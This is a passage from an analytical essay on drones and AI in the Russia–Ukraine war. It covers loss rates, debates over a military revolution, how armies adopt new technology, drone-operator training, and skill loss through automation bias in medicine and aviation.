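| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
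|---|---|
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Britain, three days of Operation Goodwood, 1944 | More than a third |
| Russia and Ukraine, first year and a half | More than half each |

An army can lose more than 100% of its tanks in a year because factories keep replacing them. Losing a little over half in 18 months works out to about a third a year, well below the rates of 1943 and 1944.

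Biddle made a similar comparison for artillery. If shells caused 85% of Russian casualties and Ukraine's estimate of those casualties was right, Ukrainian guns inflicted about eight casualties for every 100 rounds, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. Shells had become deadlier at a fairly steady pace for a century, and target-spotting drones hadn't caused a sudden jump. Biddle attributes this to armies adapting. Russia jams the satellite signals that guide Ukraine's HIMARS rockets, for example, and both sides spread out, dig in and hide.

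Critics have replied that most of the British tanks lost at Amiens broke down rather than being stopped by German fire. This is a fair objection, because breakdowns don't measure how deadly the enemy's weapons are. It removes the most dramatic figure from Biddle's comparison but leaves those for 1943 and 1944. A more serious problem is that loss rates may be low either because crews use their tanks well or because they have stopped taking them anywhere dangerous. In the second case, the tank has lost much of its value even though few are destroyed.

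Biddle also wrote before drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties. Molloy puts their share of battlefield casualties at about 80%. According to JLW Newsletter, Ukrainian drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, in strikes that the crews confirmed on video. Molloy reports that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month that year, or about 2.4 million. That is roughly 10 casualties per 100 drones, not far above Biddle's figure of eight per 100 shells.

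The price of a shot has changed much more than its deadliness. *The First-Person View Revolution and Its Implications for Land Combat* (2025), by Yacov Bengo, a retired Israeli general, and Guy N., who works for the arms manufacturer Elbit Systems, puts the price of an armed FPV drone at about $500 and a basic artillery shell at about $3,000. At those prices, each Russian casualty cost Ukraine about $5,000 by drone and $37,500 by shell. The comparison is rough, since the two casualty counts use different definitions and heavy bomber drones cost more than $500. But the gap is more than seven to one, so drones would still be cheaper even if the estimates were well off. Biddle's trend seems to have held for the deadliness of each shot, while the price has fallen sharply, as Horowitz's idea of precise mass implies.

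### The case for a revolution

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020, reads the war very differently. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), he uses "revolution" only for cases where new technology makes established doctrine unreliable and armies that keep following it stop being competitive.

Zagorodnyuk argues that control of the air has split into layers, so a force can keep enemy jets away and still be unable to stop thousands of drones flying a hundred metres up. If so, Western armies can no longer assume, as they long have, that their troops can gather and move wherever their aircraft control the sky. Ukraine also pools drone video, sensor data and soldiers' reports in a system called Delta, which can cut the time between spotting a target and attacking it to minutes. Troops who gather for a large attack therefore come under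 fire before they reach the enemy. Earlier revolutions in warfare generally helped attackers, but this one helps defenders, at least for now.

He also reports that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and inflict over 80% of enemy casualties, at least 16 times as many per person as the rest of its personnel. This gap mostly reflects the units' equipment and role, since drone crews can work only while infantry hold the ground in front of them.

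CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) had concluded the opposite, that drones gave neither side a decisive edge because each answered the other's innovations so quickly. The historian Phillips O'Brien thinks American analysts have been too attached to old ideas and kept treating tank-led assaults as the key to success while tanks were taking terrible losses.

This dispute matters less for the value of skill than it might appear. Zagorodnyuk thinks the advantage goes to whoever turns combat experience into better equipment and tactics fastest, and he considers fully autonomous weapons still immature. Even if he is right about a revolution, we could still expect skilled forces to win, though some of the skills would be new. The levelling case depends on drones making good and bad units perform about equally, which he doesn't claim.

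### Why the large attacks stopped

Bengo and N. say Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023 followed NATO doctrine and used Western weapons, and they treat its failure as conclusive evidence that those methods no longer work.

The failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive is limited evidence that drones have made tactical skill less valuable. NATO doctrine assumes control of the air, which Ukraine didn't have, so Ukraine could follow only part of it. The attackers also faced minefields and defences that Russia had spent months preparing. Britain's Operation Goodwood failed against a deep, well-hidden defence in 1944, when neither side used drones. By most accounts, small drones came to dominate the front in Ukraine only in 2024, the year after the offensive.

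Ukrainian troops also changed their methods during the offensive. The Modern War Institute's *The Battle of Novodarivka, Part I* describes an attack they planned after losing a lot of equipment at that village. This time the few tanks fired from a distance while infantry platoons advanced through parallel tree lines. One platoon kept the Russians occupied with its fire while another made the final assault. Under fire from the front and both sides, the surviving Russians withdrew.

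These are the methods of the modern system. The same army did better once it used them, even though it had received no better weapons. But the target was a single company's position, and an army that takes one company position at a time advances very slowly.

In *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, attributes the small-drone war in Ukraine to what both armies lack. He argues that Russia and Ukraine lost so many armoured and elite units early on that neither has managed large combined-arms manoeuvres since mid-2023. Neither controls the air, and artillery ammunition has become scarce, so both have to rely on small groups of infantry probing through minefields. Cheap drones are very effective against such groups. Can Kasapoğlu is far more enthusiastic about drones in *Ukraine's Drone War* (Hudson Institute, 2026), but he agrees that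 they make up for Ukraine's shortages of artillery, armour, aircraft and soldiers.

Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, raise the same possibility by comparing drones to medieval cavalry. They quote the historian Jeremy Black's view that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry", meaning that knights dominated because few rulers could raise foot soldiers disciplined enough to stand up to them. Similarly, drones may dominate in Ukraine because few units there can still attack together on a large scale.

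Drones may be part of the reason Russia can't gather large forces. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* attributes this to both drones and the loss of 4,030 tanks and 8,833 other armoured fighting vehicles by June 2025. An army that trained new armoured brigades would still have to assemble them within reach of the enemy's drones. Bronk is probably right about how the small-drone war started, but that doesn't mean well-trained new formations could now end it.

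Bronk also argues that glide bombs did more than drones to drive Ukrainian troops out of key positions in 2024 and 2025. These bombs weigh 500 to 3,000 kilograms, and Russian aircraft release them from more than 40 miles behind the front. They can demolish even deep, hardened positions. This limits the modern system, because digging in protects soldiers much less once the enemy can find them and drop a bomb that large on them. The best defence is to keep the aircraft away, which a skilled battalion can't do by itself.

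### Differences between units

The most direct test of skill would compare units that have similar equipment and fight in similar conditions. Ukraine collects some of the data needed for this comparison. Its crews filmed nearly 820,000 strikes in 2025, and their units earn points for confirmed kills. Units can spend the points on more drones and jamming equipment.

But the reward distorts the comparison, because a good unit earns more points, gets more equipment and scores higher the next month, whether or not its crews have improved. A unit's total therefore reflects its supplies and the number of Russians it faces as well as its skill.

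Hit rates are a better guide to skill than totals. The estimates for Typhoon's pilots and for Ukrainian fibre-optic drone crews both vary by a factor of three or more, though some of the variation among the fibre-optic crews comes from the cable.

Units that buy the same model of drone could also end up with very different reconnaissance, depending on how they modify the drones. A Ukrainian operator told Molloy that an ordinary Mavic, a commercial camera drone, can fly 3 kilometres, but that with his unit's changes to the antennas and signal boosters it can fly 15 kilometres out and back, if there is no jamming and the crew is lucky.

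In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two radio frequencies, 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army had enough jammers to cover the whole range everywhere. The gaps in jamming that units like Typhoon exploit keep moving, so the skill of finding them is hard to buy as a finished product.

Russia and Ukraine organise this skill differently. Many Ukrainian brigades repair and modify their own drones and share successful changes through personal contacts and messaging groups. Russia directs development from the centre. Its best-known specialised drone formation, Rubicon, which the defence ministry set up in 2024, gathers strong operators to attack Ukrainian drone crews and supply routes. Zagorodnyuk judges that each side is ahead in some areas, so the war hasn't shown that either system is better overall. But neither army treats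 drone crews as interchangeable. Russia would have little reason to gather its best pilots in one formation, or to target Ukraine's, if a novice with a guidance module could do the same work.

Most of the skill in these units seems to come from fast learning rather than long service. Many of Ukraine's best crews were civilians in 2021, and both armies lost many of their elite units early in the war. But some of these fast learners now have four years of combat experience, which almost no career soldier in NATO has.

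In a May 2025 exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy reportedly inflicted severe simulated losses on a NATO formation, according to Modern War Institute's *The Menace of Misunderstanding*. VOA's *NATO armed forces are not ready for a modern drone war* reports a similar warning from Ukraine's top drone commander.

The Modern War Institute article disputes the conclusion that armour is obsolete and argues for judging drones as part of combined arms. An exercise also can't show whether the formation's artillery would have killed the ten operators first. Still, NATO countries can buy the same kinds of drones, so the result suggests that the visitors knew something their opponents hadn't yet learned. This should worry professional armies that assume long training will be enough, but it doesn't support the claim that training no longer matters.

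Learning this way still takes time and the right habits of command. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defence analyst at CNAS, says in The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution* that small drones take significant training to use well, which limits how quickly an army can add more of them. Bolton and Nagl find in *Innovation and Adaptation* (2026) that each year of the war has strengthened the case for mission command, sometimes because armies practised it and sometimes because they failed to.

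### Infiltration in small groups

By mid-2025 Russian infantry had mostly given up large assaults. Kasapoğlu describes groups of two to five soldiers who slip in near Ukrainian positions, disrupt supplies and open gaps for motorcycles, buggies, more infantry and occasionally armour.

Soldiers have to cross what Ukrainians call the grey zone, which now extends about six miles on either side of the front. Bengo and N. write that spending more than 15 minutes in the open there often means destruction. Walking six miles takes about two hours, so a soldier would have to find cover at least eight times. Anyone who gets across has used concealment and dispersion well, or has been very lucky.

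Like Russian infantry in Ukraine, the German assault troops of 1918 moved in small groups and used cover, but they had trained to do so together with machine guns and artillery. Watling finds that Russian soldiers lack the training for complicated joint manoeuvres, which suggests that their army uses only part of the German method. If a three-man group is killed, the army can send another the next day. Bronk describes the front line as sparsely manned, which must also make it easier to slip through.

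An army with poorly trained infantry can copy enough of the modern system to keep advancing if it accepts the losses. The Spectator's *The drone delusion* (2026) estimates 35,000 Russian casualties in March 2026 alone, 33,600 of them from drones. This supports the view that having more soldiers can partly replace skill, but AI had little to do with it.

### The front in 2026

Parts of the front began to move again in early 2026, before AI guidance had spread to longer-range drones. The best-documented reason is that in February Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, the American satellite internet service, on its long-range drones.

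Melcher (2026), speaking to the US–Ukraine Security Dialogue that month, said this probably helped to restore movement. American M1 tanks had achieved little while the front was fixed, but they became useful again once they could manoeuvre. Bradley armoured vehicles had been in heavy use throughout, because their crews took many precautions against drones. Speaking soon after the event, Melcher offered the link to Starlink only as a likely explanation. If it's right, armoured crews' skills kept their value through two years in which they could seldom use them, but the crews needed a change in technology before they could do so.

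AI could close that opening again, because losing Starlink would do less harm to a Russian force that had good guidance software.

Drones caused more Russian casualties in 2026. The 240,000 confirmed for 2025 average 20,000 a month, and the estimate for March 2026 is 33,600, about two-thirds higher. Over the same period, Ukraine's annual drone output was due to rise by more than half, from the 4.5 million FPV drones that Molloy gives for 2025 to a planned seven million drones of all kinds. Extra drones alone could therefore explain most of the increase in casualties, which makes the rise weak evidence that AI guidance improved the hit rate. The two casualty figures come from different counts, so this comparison can't rule out a sizeable effect from guidance.

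Behind the front, Ukraine's longer-range drones hit fuel trucks, depots and roads, and Kasapoğlu reports that repeated attacks caused a severe fuel shortage in occupied Crimea. AI guidance probably matters more for these strikes than in the trenches. Fuel shortages weaken good and bad units alike, which is one of the better arguments that AI erodes the advantage of skilled forces.

According to a Hoover Institution article, drones have made exposed troops and vehicles easier to hit but have been less useful for seizing and holding territory. After the robot attack near Kharkiv in December 2024, infantry still had to occupy the position. Kasapoğlu reports that in April 2026 Ukrainian units captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. President Zelenskyy has said the army will receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, so such attacks may become common. Zagorodnyuk judged in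 April 2026 that most of the intelligence in drone warfare was still human, and a crew that takes a trench by remote control has to coordinate its machines much as a platoon leader coordinates soldiers.

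## Which armed forces can put AI to use?

Any NATO country could buy the drones, guidance modules and downloadable models that Ukrainian drone units use, but buying them wouldn't make its own units as good as Ukraine's. Rival forces have often had equal access to a new technology, and some have used it much better than others. The argument that cheap AI will remove the advantage of skilled forces assumes instead that armies with equal access to it will use it about equally well.

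### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that once everyone knows about a military innovation, whether an armed force adopts it depends mostly on how much money it costs and how far the force has to reorganise to use it. A force's adoption capacity is the money it has and its flexibility to reorganise.

Expensive innovations that fit easily into existing forces favour rich states, and Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this group. Cheap but disruptive innovations favour newcomers. Al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing, which costs little, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which already had methods that worked, never did. Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major reorganisation. Most navies never tried to copy them and instead bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten other countries' carriers.

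The table extends this scheme to drones.

| | Little reorganisation | A lot of reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Expensive** | Nuclear weapons | Aircraft carriers |
| **Cheap** | A guidance module for a drone the army already flies | Suicide bombing; a force built around cheap drones |

A $300 module should spread quickly among armies that already have drone crews. A force built around cheap drones also needs new units, schools and career paths, and generals willing to cut something else to pay for them.

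Aircraft carriers show how much the reorganisation matters. Britain had them first but, as Scharre notes, fell behind partly because it put its air force in charge of naval aviation. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, adds that the Royal Navy was so committed to battleships that it at first valued carriers almost entirely for launching aircraft to spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and saw that a carrier could strike on its own. Even a navy that understands this may fail to put it into practice, as the Soviet Union did after decades of trying to master carrier warfare.

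The American navy was only relatively quick to adapt to aircraft carriers. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes a 1929 exercise in which the carrier *Saratoga* surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal, and a 1932 exercise in which the *Lexington* carried out a mock air attack on Pearl Harbor. The official evaluations focused on what had gone wrong in the operations and contained little about what the results meant for strategy. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King's guidance warned against using carriers for sustained attacks.

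The theory is difficult to test because flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of an armed group, reasoning that older organisations are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, think size would be a better measure. The two measures give different results for Ukraine, whose army dates only from 1991 but is now one of the largest in Europe. Horowitz also acknowledges that it can be hard to know whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried, which makes it easy to explain any result afterwards.

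One of his forecasts does support the theory. In 2018 he wrote that Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone video doesn't threaten anyone's career, but that replacing a few advanced crewed aircraft with many cheap drones would meet resistance. By 2026 Maven supported almost all American strikes on Iran, while the American programmes for cheap drones were well behind schedule. Part of the difference may be that software is easier to distribute than drones are to build.

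### Copying a weapon

An army has to get hold of a technology before it can adopt it, and the most advanced weapons have become harder to get. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that, contrary to common belief, a rising power can no longer cheaply copy what the leader has invented. In the early 1900s, Germany caught up with the British Dreadnought battleship within a few years. Japan mostly used British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 it had two battleships faster and heavier than their British counterparts. China, however, struggled to match the American F-22 fighter, even with extensive cyber espionage.

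Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Much of what engineers learn in making all this work is held in the habits of experienced teams and never recorded on a blueprint, so a spy who steals the drawings doesn't get it.

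This argument mostly doesn't apply to cheap drones, because they aren't complex enough to keep a small company from copying them. SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, made LUCAS, the American copy of Iran's Shahed. According to Steckler, the company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was in combat less than a year later.

The complicated parts of an AI drone are its chips, which are sold commercially. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) examines 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, including 57% of the processors, and less than 9% came from China. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which Russia obtained despite sanctions. Russia can't make such chips, and it doesn't train the largest language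 models. Its developers adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, such as the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek.

The barrier Gilli and Gilli describe doesn't stop anyone from getting these weapons, but their point about know-how applies to using them as well as building them. A brigade can't download the know-how to get good results from cheap drones, because it has to fit together pilots, repair shops, radio specialists, software and artillery, all of which keep changing.

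### American drones and American operators

Long success may make an armed force slower to adopt AI. A military that has won with a particular method promotes the people who are good at it, and they have little reason to replace it. If success has this effect, established professional forces will adopt AI more slowly than armies fighting for survival, partly because of their skill in the old methods.

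Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists eight kinds of barrier in the US military: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. His best example, on culture, is an American task force in Iraq in 2006 that paired drones with Apache attack helicopters and kept changing its equipment and methods as it learned. Its commander said missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% for either aircraft alone.

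The Army adopted the pairing but not the experimenting. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone, mainly to extend what the helicopter pilots could see. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed because they had better drones in the field. The Army nevertheless kept the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the idea.

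The Replicator programme shows how bureaucracy can slow the adoption of autonomous weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, and most of them were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each. Ukraine could buy more than a hundred of its own small drones for the price of one Switchblade. The programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the services' existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its warhead.

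Steckler expects a major war to remove most of these barriers, though it couldn't quickly produce factories and non-Chinese components. He may be right that peace explains slow adoption better than professionalism does. The American military spent a decade on the Shadow but put LUCAS and language models to use against Iran within months. Yet even in wartime Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-optic ones, as too crude, and gave way only after Russia had gained an early lead.

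In 2026 the US Army's shortage shifted from drones to trained operators. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, said in September that the Army had enough small attack drones to equip every squad but still had to train soldiers to fly them, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Units had accepted 12,080 drones from the programme's first round of purchases. Merkl wants soldiers to treat jamming as routine, like reading a map. More drones are coming. *The Dawn of the Drone Wars* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has asked for $53.6 billion for the programme in fiscal 2027. A leader of the 25th Infantry Division had already said in October 2025 that squads and smaller teams should not have drones, because units can handle only so many (Seck, 2025, *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry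 Division leader says*).

The Army has responded with new jobs and courses.

| Course | Who takes it | Length | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical drone specialist (15X) | Recruits and soldiers changing jobs | 15 weeks | More than 250 graduates by late August; 770 planned by the end of the year |
| Robotics and Technology Integrators Course | Special operations soldiers | 18 weeks | First class graduated on 29 May |
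| Robotic Autonomous Systems Leader Tactics Course | Officers and sergeants | 3 weeks | Three trial courses planned |

The 15X specialists learn to assemble, repair and fly drones of all sizes against a mock enemy. Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* that classes have about 30 students. The Army would need about 17 more classes in four months to reach 770 specialists, and even then it would have one for every 16 drones in that first purchase. The real shortage is smaller than that ratio suggests, because other soldiers fly drones too and every recruit now gets a basic introduction. But Ukraine's volunteer organisations have trained people on a far larger scale.

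The instructors revise the 15X course for every class and try to train people who can learn a new machine in a few hours. They have good reason to, because Matlack and Gill found that a drone becomes vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. A drone built on the first day of a 15-week course would be more than halfway through that period by graduation.

The special operations course trains integrators, who can take a drone apart, alter it and rebuild it for a problem that the standard version can't solve. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) distinguishes them from operators, who fly and maintain a drone well. The students learn networking, radio and machine learning, and finish with two weeks against a live opponent who is free to do anything. Special operations forces have also created a career for such people, the 390A robotics technician. In *The Army is planning for a new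 robotics technician MOS*, the general in charge of the school told Task & Purpose that managing the technology is too demanding for someone who has another job and has taken only a single course.

The Army's decision to create three courses and two careers suggests that it doesn't expect guidance software to make training unnecessary soon. The courses also suggest that the Army thinks it is far behind. In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers took part in an exercise in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators, and the Ukrainians outperformed them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, Horowitz attributes the result to four and a half years of practice that training in the United States can't reproduce. The Americans were professionals who lacked that experience, so the exercise is better evidence of the value of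 recent war experience than of any weakness in professional soldiers.

The Army then decided to end an airborne battalion's special role in Europe, which was to work out how to use drones. It had assigned the role less than a year earlier. Horowitz acknowledges that the decision may have more to do with a new chief of staff undoing his predecessor's work, and with the American withdrawal from Europe, than with doubts about drones.

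### Two armies that learned during the war

Ruzic describes four parts of Ukraine's way of adopting technology. Charities such as Come Back Alive raise money from the public and can meet a unit's request within days. Brave1, a government programme, moves civilian technology into combat within weeks. Software developers work close to the units and send them updates during the fighting. Small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers work as one group instead of as buyers and sellers. Horowitz reports that Ukraine updates its drone software about every six weeks, so a drone design could get about four updates in the six months before it becomes vulnerable. American weapons programmes typically take five to ten years to turn an idea into a weapon in service.

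Ruzic doesn't think another country could copy this system in peacetime. It depends on regulators who accept risks they would normally forbid, a public that pays for weapons directly, and engineers willing to work near the front. People do this because they would otherwise lose their country.

Russia's army looked rigid and technically backward early in the war. Bondar, who followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers, describes how it improved. Civilian engineers and volunteers build a drone in a makeshift workshop, and units try it in combat. If it works, the state pays to standardise and mass-produce it. The Molniya, a simple drone, went from workshop to mass production this way. Zagorodnyuk's view that Russia directs development from the centre is therefore only partly right, since on Bondar's account the state often steps in after someone else has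 had the idea.

Private Russian drone schools change their lessons faster than the army's schools, let students test new drones at length, and pass the students' complaints to the engineers. Bondar considers such training central to Russian combat power. Makers of established weapons also deal directly with their users. Ruzic writes that when crews of the Lancet attack drone report a weakness, the manufacturer responds within weeks. Russia claimed in mid-2024 that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, but it also exports the weapon and so has an incentive to overstate the figure.

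The Russian government expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, and wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022. These are goals, and many of the specialists would work in civilian jobs. Russia has also accepted risks that other armies would not. Ukrainian analysts found that the V2U, a drone that picks its own targets, carried no equipment for a pilot to control it. Russia has kept using and modifying the drone despite civilian casualties.

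Horowitz judges that Ukraine is adopting faster than its much larger enemy, while Bondar is more impressed by how well Russia puts good ideas into mass production. Both could be right. Ukraine needed public money, engineers near the front and officials who would not obstruct the work. Russia needed foreign chips, a state able to pay for mass production, and a willingness to let outsiders do what its own institutions did badly.

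The Russian army adopted drones successfully even though its infantry still can't carry out complicated manoeuvres, so a military doesn't need to be skilled in the traditional sense to use the new technology well. But it still needed training as well as software. Russia and Ukraine both trained drone crews on a huge scale, and in both countries much of that training began outside the regular army.

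### Weaker states and armed groups

Russia and Ukraine have large industries and many engineers, but most of the weak actors that cheap AI is supposed to help have neither. Under the theory, their prospects are still fairly good. A young armed group has no fighter pilots who might resist the change and no old programmes to protect. If small drones are cheap, it lacks only what money and flexibility don't supply, such as industry and engineers.

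The best-known case comes from Libya, where a United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces of the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against General Haftar's retreating troops the year before. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. How much the AI did is uncertain, because the manufacturer has denied that the Kargu-2 attacks anyone without an operator's approval, and the panel did not say how many attacks the drones made on their own.

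Tripoli clearly had a great deal of outside help. Turkey supplied the drones, sent military advisers, and provided the missiles and jammers that had let the government's larger drones hit targets again. The panel considered Turkish technology decisive in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. It reported that Haftar's units had no training in defending themselves against such weapons and usually fled in disorder, as Biddle would expect of troops who can't hide or disperse. Tripoli's case shows that a weak government can field AI weapons, but gives little evidence that it can do so alone.

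An armed group without a patron could adopt AI drones more easily now than in 2020, since the guidance modules cost a few hundred dollars and the models are free. It would probably do well at first, especially against stationary targets or enemies who hadn't faced such drones before. Keeping the advantage would be harder, because the group would need its own people, a seller or a friendly state willing to update the software each time the enemy adapted. The older armed groups Horowitz studied failed to adopt a cheap method because they were reluctant to change how they operated. With AI drones, the more likely failure is that a group adopts them eagerly but can't keep the software up to date.

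### Learning speed as a skill

Because equipment and software go out of date so quickly, the scarce ability may be learning, by people and by the organisation around them. Professional forces have some advantages in this, including schools, staffs who collect lessons, and soldiers who stay long enough to live through several changes. But their promotion boards can discourage learning. In Steckler's account of the Shadow, the force rewarded people for persisting with a failing idea and gave junior leaders no good way to report that it was failing.

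The Pacific war shows that a more skilled force can be slower to learn. Japan began the war with better carrier aircraft, more experienced pilots and a more developed doctrine than the Americans. But its training system was narrow and slow to change, and it couldn't replace its expert crews when they died. The American carriers fought badly in late 1942. At the battle of Santa Cruz in October, fighter control broke down and the carrier *Hornet* sank. Admirals wrote critiques and proposals, and the following March the navy's headquarters circulated an analysis of the failures. By mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet had a new common doctrine that let commanders move carriers between groups without retraining their crews. By early 1944 the Americans had a system of carrier warfare that Japan couldn't match.

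American shipyards were also launching far more carriers than Japan's, so learning wasn't the only American advantage. Jones finds little evidence that the navy as an institution responded quickly in 1942, and credits a handful of admirals with starting the learning process informally. The ocean and the shipyards gave them more than a year to do this, while Ukraine's drone crews usually have a few weeks to adapt.

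## Does reliance on AI wear down professional skill?

Japan's carrier force lost much of its skill when its expert crews died. A professional force could also lose skill in peacetime, without casualties, if its people let software do the work that keeps them skilled. Its lead would then shrink even if weaker armies never improved. In the earlier invented example, the trained drone crew hits three times as often as the untrained one without AI. If the trained crew came to depend on guidance software and its unaided hit rate fell from 60% to 40%, it would hit only twice as often as the untrained crew when the software failed.

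Trained people may get worse at a task they no longer do themselves. Newcomers may never get good at it, because the machine now does the simple work they would have learned from. People who still have the skill may fail to use it because they accept the machine's advice when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The measurements of lost skill come from doctors and airline pilots, so they apply to soldiers only by analogy. Researchers have now tested automation bias in an experiment with future army officers.

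### Skills that fade without practice

The best-known result comes from Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. All of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In comments carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

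The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so another change at the clinics could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone. For example, the clinics did far more colonoscopies after the software arrived, and busier doctors may find less.

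A Norwegian trial didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
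|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced doctors neither gained from the software nor lost any measurable skill after using it. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but Pedersen and colleagues saw no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients. The trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the conflicting results don't come from rival research groups. The Polish result is a warning, but other researchers still need to confirm it.

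Airlines have used automation for much longer. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed, killing 228 people. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested which skills pilots lose. They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots still handled the controls and scanned the instruments fairly well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step, and noticing that an instrument had failed.

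If soldiers are similar, a drone pilot who lets software steer the last stretch may keep the ability to steer for years. An officer who lets software keep track of the battle is probably at greater risk of losing that skill. This is a concern for professional forces because their advantage lies more in following a battle than in handling controls.

### The work juniors learn on

Young officers have traditionally learned to understand a battle by doing dull jobs, such as plotting reports on a map or working out how much fuel a battalion needs. Language models are good at this work. The Special Competitive Studies Project estimates that up to 64% of an officer's daily workload is exposed to AI in some specialties.

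Some officers welcome greater reliance on AI. A writer for the Modern War Institute estimates that leaders have spent as much as 80% of their time processing information, and wants AI to reverse that ratio so that they can spend most of their time thinking. This makes sense for a colonel who has already processed thousands of reports, but a lieutenant who has never done so may not recognise a bad summary. MilitarySpot's *Army Embraces AI to Speed Knowledge to Force* reports that when the directorate that writes US Army doctrine tried out language models, one made an error that the user caught only through expert knowledge of the subject.

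Civilian evidence on whether beginners learn from AI is mixed. The customer support agents described earlier kept some of their improvement when the software failed, while the Norwegian doctors kept no measurable improvement. This may be because the support software showed agents a good answer they could remember, while the colonoscopy software only marked a spot on the screen. If so, what juniors learn depends a lot on whether the tool shows its reasoning or only its result.

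An army might not notice the loss of skill for a long time. According to a War on the Rocks article on army education, the benefits of education appear only years later, when leaders have to use what they learned. Lieutenants who let AI do the dull jobs in 2026, for example, won't command battalions until the 2040s.

### Accepting wrong advice

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to an automated system that misidentified the aircraft and partly to a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Wrongly overruling an automated system can be worse. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,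 2026), the ship's combat system had identified the airliner correctly, but the crew, under great stress, overruled it.

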